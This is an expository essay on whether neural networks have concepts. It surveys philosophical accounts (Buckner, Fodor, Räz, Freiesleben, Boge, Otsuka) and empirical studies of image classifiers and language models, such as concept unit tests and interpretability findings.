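The nine-year-old who says the dyed animal is still a raccoon can do more than recognise raccoons. Philosophers disagree about how much more a network must do to have a concept. Some think sorting new photographs already takes a kind of abstraction. Others think networks have a substitute that can replace a concept in some tasks but fails in others.

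### Abstraction by leaving things out

Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke thought that general ideas come from experience. On their account, we meet particular dogs, keep what they have in common and leave out the rest. But the empiricists never explained how the mind leaves out the rest. In 2018 the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that convolutional networks contain a mechanism for doing this, and he developed the view in a 2023 book.

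Pooling lets a network discard some differences between pictures, such as where a feature appears. Suppose four units use the same weights to detect a spaniel's ear in four parts of a picture. With the ear at the top left, their activations are 0.9, 0, 0.1 and 0. With the ear at the bottom right, they are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.9. A pooling unit that passes on only the largest number gives 0.9 both times, so later layers receive a signal that the ear is present but not where it is. A network that repeats this over many layers can discard more complicated differences too.

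Buckner thinks this kind of abstraction explains why the networks succeed at so many tasks. Freiesleben points out that Buckner doesn't claim that the results are human concepts or that single units hold them. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 supports Buckner's view, because its later units respond to a head whichever way it faces. But networks also discard information that people would keep. Some computed pictures look like noise to a person but produce nearly the same late activations as a photograph of a dog.

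### Similar in what respect?

Edmund Husserl objected to the empiricist theory at the start of the twentieth century, and Jerry Fodor later made much the same objection. A Welsh springer is like an Irish setter in colour and like an English springer in build. To group the spaniels together, you have to compare the dogs in the right respect, and it seems you must already have the category to know which respect that is. If the right respect is the one in which earlier groups of dogs were similar, the same question arises about those groups, and so on for ever.

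A formula that Otsuka gives for the distance between two things, a and b, makes the problem easy to see:

distance = Σ_i w_i |x_i(a) − x_i(b)|

Here x_i is the value of property i, and w_i is how much that property counts. Suppose we score redness and leg length from 0 to 10. The Welsh springer gets 9 and 3, the Irish setter 10 and 8, and the English springer 2 and 5. If both properties count equally, the Welsh springer is 6 away from the setter and 9 from the English springer. If leg length counts three times as much as redness, the distances are 16 and 13, so the Welsh springer is now closer to the English springer.

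Training determines how much each property counts in an ordinary classifier. Nobody has to specify that build matters, because training adjusts whatever weights reduce the error. People did use their own breed categories to label the photographs, so part of the answer came from them. But DINOv3 produced descriptions that separate most of the breeds without any labels, so labelling can't be the whole explanation. The philosophers Clatterbuck and Gentry argue more generally that learning can transform the space of features itself and so create new similarities. They are answering another of Fodor's arguments, that nobody can learn a radically new concept if concepts are definitions and all learning is hypothesis testing.

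The second part of the objection is harder to answer. If every spaniel is a dog and this animal is a spaniel, it follows that this animal is a dog. The argument works only if "spaniel" means the same thing both times. If the second statement is about things rather like spaniels, the conclusion doesn't follow. Husserl and Fodor concluded that similarity can never be enough for a concept, because a concept has to be exactly the same each time we use it. A classifier gives the same label, 218, to very different photographs, but so would a machine that had memorised them. The answer depends on whether anything inside the network works like a reusable symbol.

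### Fodor's demands as tests

In 1998, Fodor listed five requirements for concepts. Concepts must be mental things that act as causes and effects, they must apply to things in the world, and they must be parts of thoughts and of one another. Many of them must be learned, and different people must be able to share them. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned most of this list into four tests in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*.

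The researchers made artificial pictures in 18 categories with invented names. Each category combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, had ovals with clean edges in a horizontal layout. Three of the five networks had already trained on ImageNet or on captioned pictures, and the other two started from random weights. They trained simple classifiers to identify the category and each of its three parts from a network's description of the picture.

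| Test | What should happen | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | The label depends on the shape, layout and edge, whatever else changes | About 98% correct |
| Types | A detector for "horizontal" also works in categories it wasn't trained on | About 75% correct after training on one category per layout, and better with more |
| Modularity | Removing the layout leaves the shape and edge readable | Largely passed |
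| Causes | Removing the layout spoils only those labels that depend on layout | All five networks failed |

In the last test, a "dax" and a "slup" differ only in layout, while a dax and a "blick" differ in shape. If a network builds "dax" out of its parts, then removing the layout information should make it confuse a dax with a slup but not with a blick. But even after the layout detector stopped working, the networks' labels still matched the correct layout far more often than chance.

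The network may store "oval and horizontal" as a separate item and base the label on that instead of on the two parts. The removal method may also be at fault. It deleted only the direction that best separated the layouts, so the label could have depended on another copy of the same information. When Lovering and Pavlick deleted more directions, they damaged everything. In the later study of birds, switching off a direction for yellow feathers changed the network's label from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, which is the kind of change Fodor demands. But that example was selected, whereas the failure in Lovering and Pavlick's study was general.

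In a harder version of the first test, colour went with category during training. Even when 99% of the daxes in training were red, the networks with earlier training got about 75% right once colour no longer matched category, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Lovering and Pavlick also point out that a program built entirely from explicit symbols can learn to rely on a misleading cue. Relying on one, as the classifier that took huskies on snow for wolves did, therefore doesn't show that a system has no concepts.

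### Extension, meaning and a part in the answer

Räz treats having a concept as having certain abilities, and does not require consciousness. Räz also uses a distinction between extension and meaning that goes back to Gottlob Frege. The extension of "Welsh springer" is all Welsh springers, and its meaning is what someone understands about them. A network learns part of an extension from labelled photographs. To have some of the meaning, it must also represent relations, such as a cat being an animal and usually having fur.

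His evidence that networks learn such relations comes from features that several labels share. Fur helps to identify both cats and dogs, although no label mentions it, and a network trained on scenes used an aeroplane detector for both airfields and hangars. This shows that the networks learn more than a list of separate labels. But a classifier mainly uses fur to identify cats. A person can also infer fur from "cat", for example when only the animal's eyes show under a bed, and an ordinary classifier never has to do that.

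According to Freiesleben, Räz finds the evidence for concepts in individual units compelling. But Räz's own paper makes the more careful claim that networks also spread concepts over many neurons, and probably over several layers. It cites an experiment in which researchers reused a trained network for a new task. They got worse results when they kept only some of its middle layers fixed than when they kept all of them fixed, which suggests that neighbouring layers hold features jointly.

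Freiesleben's two conditions are that a part of the network responds to the concept and plays its role in the prediction. Neither condition requires a mind. He uses "represents" in the same sense as when we say that m represents mass in Newton's laws. He also thinks learning a concept comes in degrees. For example, a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition.

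He calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. People can reuse large parts of a trained network for new tasks, and he takes this to show that the network has learned reliable, general features. Humans might not use those features, so his evidence for human concepts comes from TCAV tests, such as one in which a network relied on colours like red to recognise fire engines. Because of adversarial examples, he believes that networks also learn useful concepts that no human has, and he suspects these outnumber the human ones. His doubts about single units don't weaken either conclusion.

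### Functional concept proxies

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, asks for more than Räz or Freiesleben, though he tries to keep his demands modest. He doesn't require language, because he wants one account to cover people and other animals. An example he takes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp is a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The first dog seems to represent the two animals and the two roles separately, and to combine them as needed. From cases like this Boge arrives at four conditions for a concept:

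- It is fairly stable, so that the animal uses the same representation on different occasions.
- Experience can revise it, and it can gain connections to other meaningful representations.
- It can combine with other representations in a systematic way.
- The animal can use it when the thing it represents isn't there.

Boge thinks that networks have something less, which he calls a functional concept proxy. The word "proxy" is the one we use for a person who votes in your place at a meeting but doesn't take over the rest of your job. His definition, slightly simplified, is relative to a set of tasks, T:

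x is a functional concept proxy for T if x has the same causal role as a stable, revisable mental representation in every task in T, but not in some task outside T.

Suppose a network's task is to label clear photographs of dogs. A group of its units might cause the answer "Welsh springer" for exactly the photographs that a breeder would label that way using their concept of the breed. Outside this task, the breeder can also say how many of the dog's legs are hidden behind a sofa. If the units can't contribute to any answer of that kind, they are a proxy for the breeder's concept.

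The definition is very permissive. When a reviewer asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for "person", Boge answered that it presumably does, because its designers built one in. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies by themselves. He describes a network that learned to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum by passing all its information through three units. One unit came to match the damping of the pendulum and another the strength of its spring, while the third was hardly active. In a less familiar problem, a network might find a similarly useful quantity for which scientists had no concept.

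He gives several reasons for withholding the word "concept". One is that using a concept sometimes depends partly on consciousness. You can imagine a triangle, vary its sides and see that its angles always add up to the same amount, but there is little evidence that networks are conscious. He gives more weight to the connections between concepts. A student may at first know only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics", then keep adding to the concept for years. Training a network to reduce one fixed error puts much less pressure on it to form such connections.

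Boge's main evidence comes from a network that generated pictures of rooms. In 2018 David Bau and colleagues found that some units in such networks produced particular things, such as trees. The more tree units they switched off, the fewer trees appeared. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges. Nobody who understands what a bed is would think that smudges belong in bedrooms, so Boge concludes that the network had learned only which patterns of pixels occur together.

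This argument is weaker than it looks. Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused the smudges. If the furniture remained when the smudges disappeared, the smudges weren't part of whatever the network had stored about beds. Similarly, a painter with a dirty brush may leave a mark on every bed he paints without thinking that beds have marks.

Boge also argues from adversarial examples. If a little make-up could get a wanted man past a police officer, he says, we would doubt that the officer was recognising him properly. But Lovering and Pavlick point out that a person who mistakes a cat for a skunk still has the concept of a cat. The person can usually look again and use other knowledge to correct the mistake, which the classifier can't do. Boge's point about missing connections explains this difference better than the mistakes do.

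### Pigeons, a parrot and people in a hurry

Boge's conditions would probably exclude some animals, or at least some of the evidence about them. Irene Pepperberg's parrot Alex does well by these conditions, however. Alex answered questions about whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape, including objects and colours new to the test. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, whose account Boge uses, think that answering such questions takes a small network of concepts. In their view, an animal that has the concept of one colour must also have concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours.

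The pigeons that searched photographs for trees sorted new pictures well, but those experiments didn't test whether a pigeon could combine "tree" with anything else or use it with no tree in view. On that evidence Boge would have no reason to credit them with more than a proxy, though other experiments might give him one. He allows that some organisms may have proxies and not concepts. The infants whose category of dogs included cats are a similar case. Their category depended on the last dozen pictures, so it may not have been stable enough to count as a concept.

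Human adults have concepts by any reasonable standard, but their quick recognition may not by itself meet the conditions for having a concept. People who only glanced at an altered animal often gave the usual number of legs. A test that allowed only such a glance would make a person seem to have a proxy for "dog". An ordinary classifier always works from the equivalent of a glance, because it processes the photograph once and has no further information to use.

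Boge cites research finding that people with Alzheimer's disease tend to fail on the same items whether they have to name them, sort them, match words to pictures or give definitions. This suggests that one store of knowledge serves all these tasks. But the older image-and-language models could have the ability to name a breed from a photograph or to describe it from its name without having the other, so they didn't seem to have one well-connected store.

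Boge expected that systems combining several kinds of input would make his scepticism harder to defend, and newer models meet more of his conditions. A model that can say that the strawberry in a picture is blue and that strawberries are usually red has combined "blue" with "strawberry" and used knowledge that the picture contradicts. Newer models are less impressive at revision. Two examples and a hint helped GPT-4.1 a great deal with altered animals but helped o4-mini much less. GPT-4.1's weights did not change, so it would lose the improvement in a new conversation.

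### Concepts inside language models

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest, conceptual level, a model links different descriptions or appearances of one thing to a single direction. At the second, it connects these directions to represent facts and keeps track of the current state of the world. At the highest, it finds a single principle that explains many facts. For a Welsh springer, the three levels might be recognising the breed in a photograph or a description, knowing that this particular dog has lost a leg, and understanding that breed depends on descent, so dyeing a dog's coat doesn't change its breed.

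Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the first level is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers set its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. So the direction met both of Freiesleben's conditions. Beckmann and Queloz add that a concept must be something one can apply wrongly, and they think training can make such mistakes possible. If training preserved the direction because it helped with text about the bridge, applying it to the model itself is a mistake.

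Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the second level with a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of every square from its activations. When they changed the stored colour of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. The models that answered "four" for a five-legged dog lacked this ability, since they didn't update a general fact to fit the case in front of them. Even the Othello model seemed to rely less on its stored board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough. Beckmann and Queloz think language models normally mix such representations with simpler rules. If so, a model could have a good representation of dogs and still use a shortcut to answer a question about one.

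### Which disagreements are about the word

Otsuka sorts theories of concepts into four families by their mathematics, and each family draws attention to a different ability. He does not say which theory describes people or networks.

| Family | What a concept is | Closest case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstraction | A place in a hierarchy, where more general concepts have fewer defining properties and more members | Adding up the probabilities of 118 breeds to get "dog", with people supplying the list |
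| Similarity | A region of a space in which similar things are close together | Class weight vectors that work as prototypes |
| Function | A rule for which properties can go together | The autoencoder that used the proportions of cats and dogs |
| Invariance | Whatever stays the same when a thing changes in certain ways | Dog-head units that respond to either direction |

In the last family, a network's description f is invariant to a change g if f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is a picture and g might be flipping it left to right. The units that respond to heads facing either way are nearly invariant to this flip. The left-facing and right-facing units instead swap activations, so their activations reflect the change. Otsuka thinks that a good concept involves both invariance and sensitivity to such changes, because someone who knows dogs expects a dog to look different from behind and still be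 the same dog.

Ordinary classifiers fit the similarity family best. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, reports evidence that categories in networks tend to form convex regions, as psychologists have long supposed they do in people. In a convex region, every point on a straight line between two members is also a member. A classifier's last layer guarantees convex regions, because if "Welsh springer" scores highest for two descriptions, it also scores highest for any average of them. More interestingly, Jensen reports that training without labels produces convex regions too, and that networks with more convex regions then learn specialised tasks better.

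The psychologist Hampton thinks that similarity may account for many everyday concepts, but that natural kinds and mathematical concepts may work differently. A dog's breed depends partly on its descent, which even a perfect map of how dogs look would leave out.

Much of the argument between Buckner, Räz and Boge is therefore about the word "concept". They could agree on every result for an ImageNet classifier and still disagree about whether to call what it has a concept, because Boge requires systematic recombination and Räz doesn't. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) suggests a way round this by listing thirteen operations that researchers associate with concepts. They include judging similarity, extending a concept to new cases and combining simple concepts into complex ones. A classifier clearly does the second, but its list of labels gives it no way to express such combinations.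 Once we know which operations a network can perform, it matters less which of them the word "concept" covers.

Other disagreements are about facts. Boge and Buckner agree that networks may find useful patterns that people overlook, but they disagree about how much adversarial examples set networks apart from people. Buckner points out that people can often guess the label a network gave to an adversarial picture. Boge replies that the experiments used only a favourable selection of pictures. A larger, less selective sample would test whether people can guess the labels more generally. Experiments could also test whether networks meet Fodor's demand for causes. A better way of removing "horizontal" would show whether the networks build a dax from its parts.
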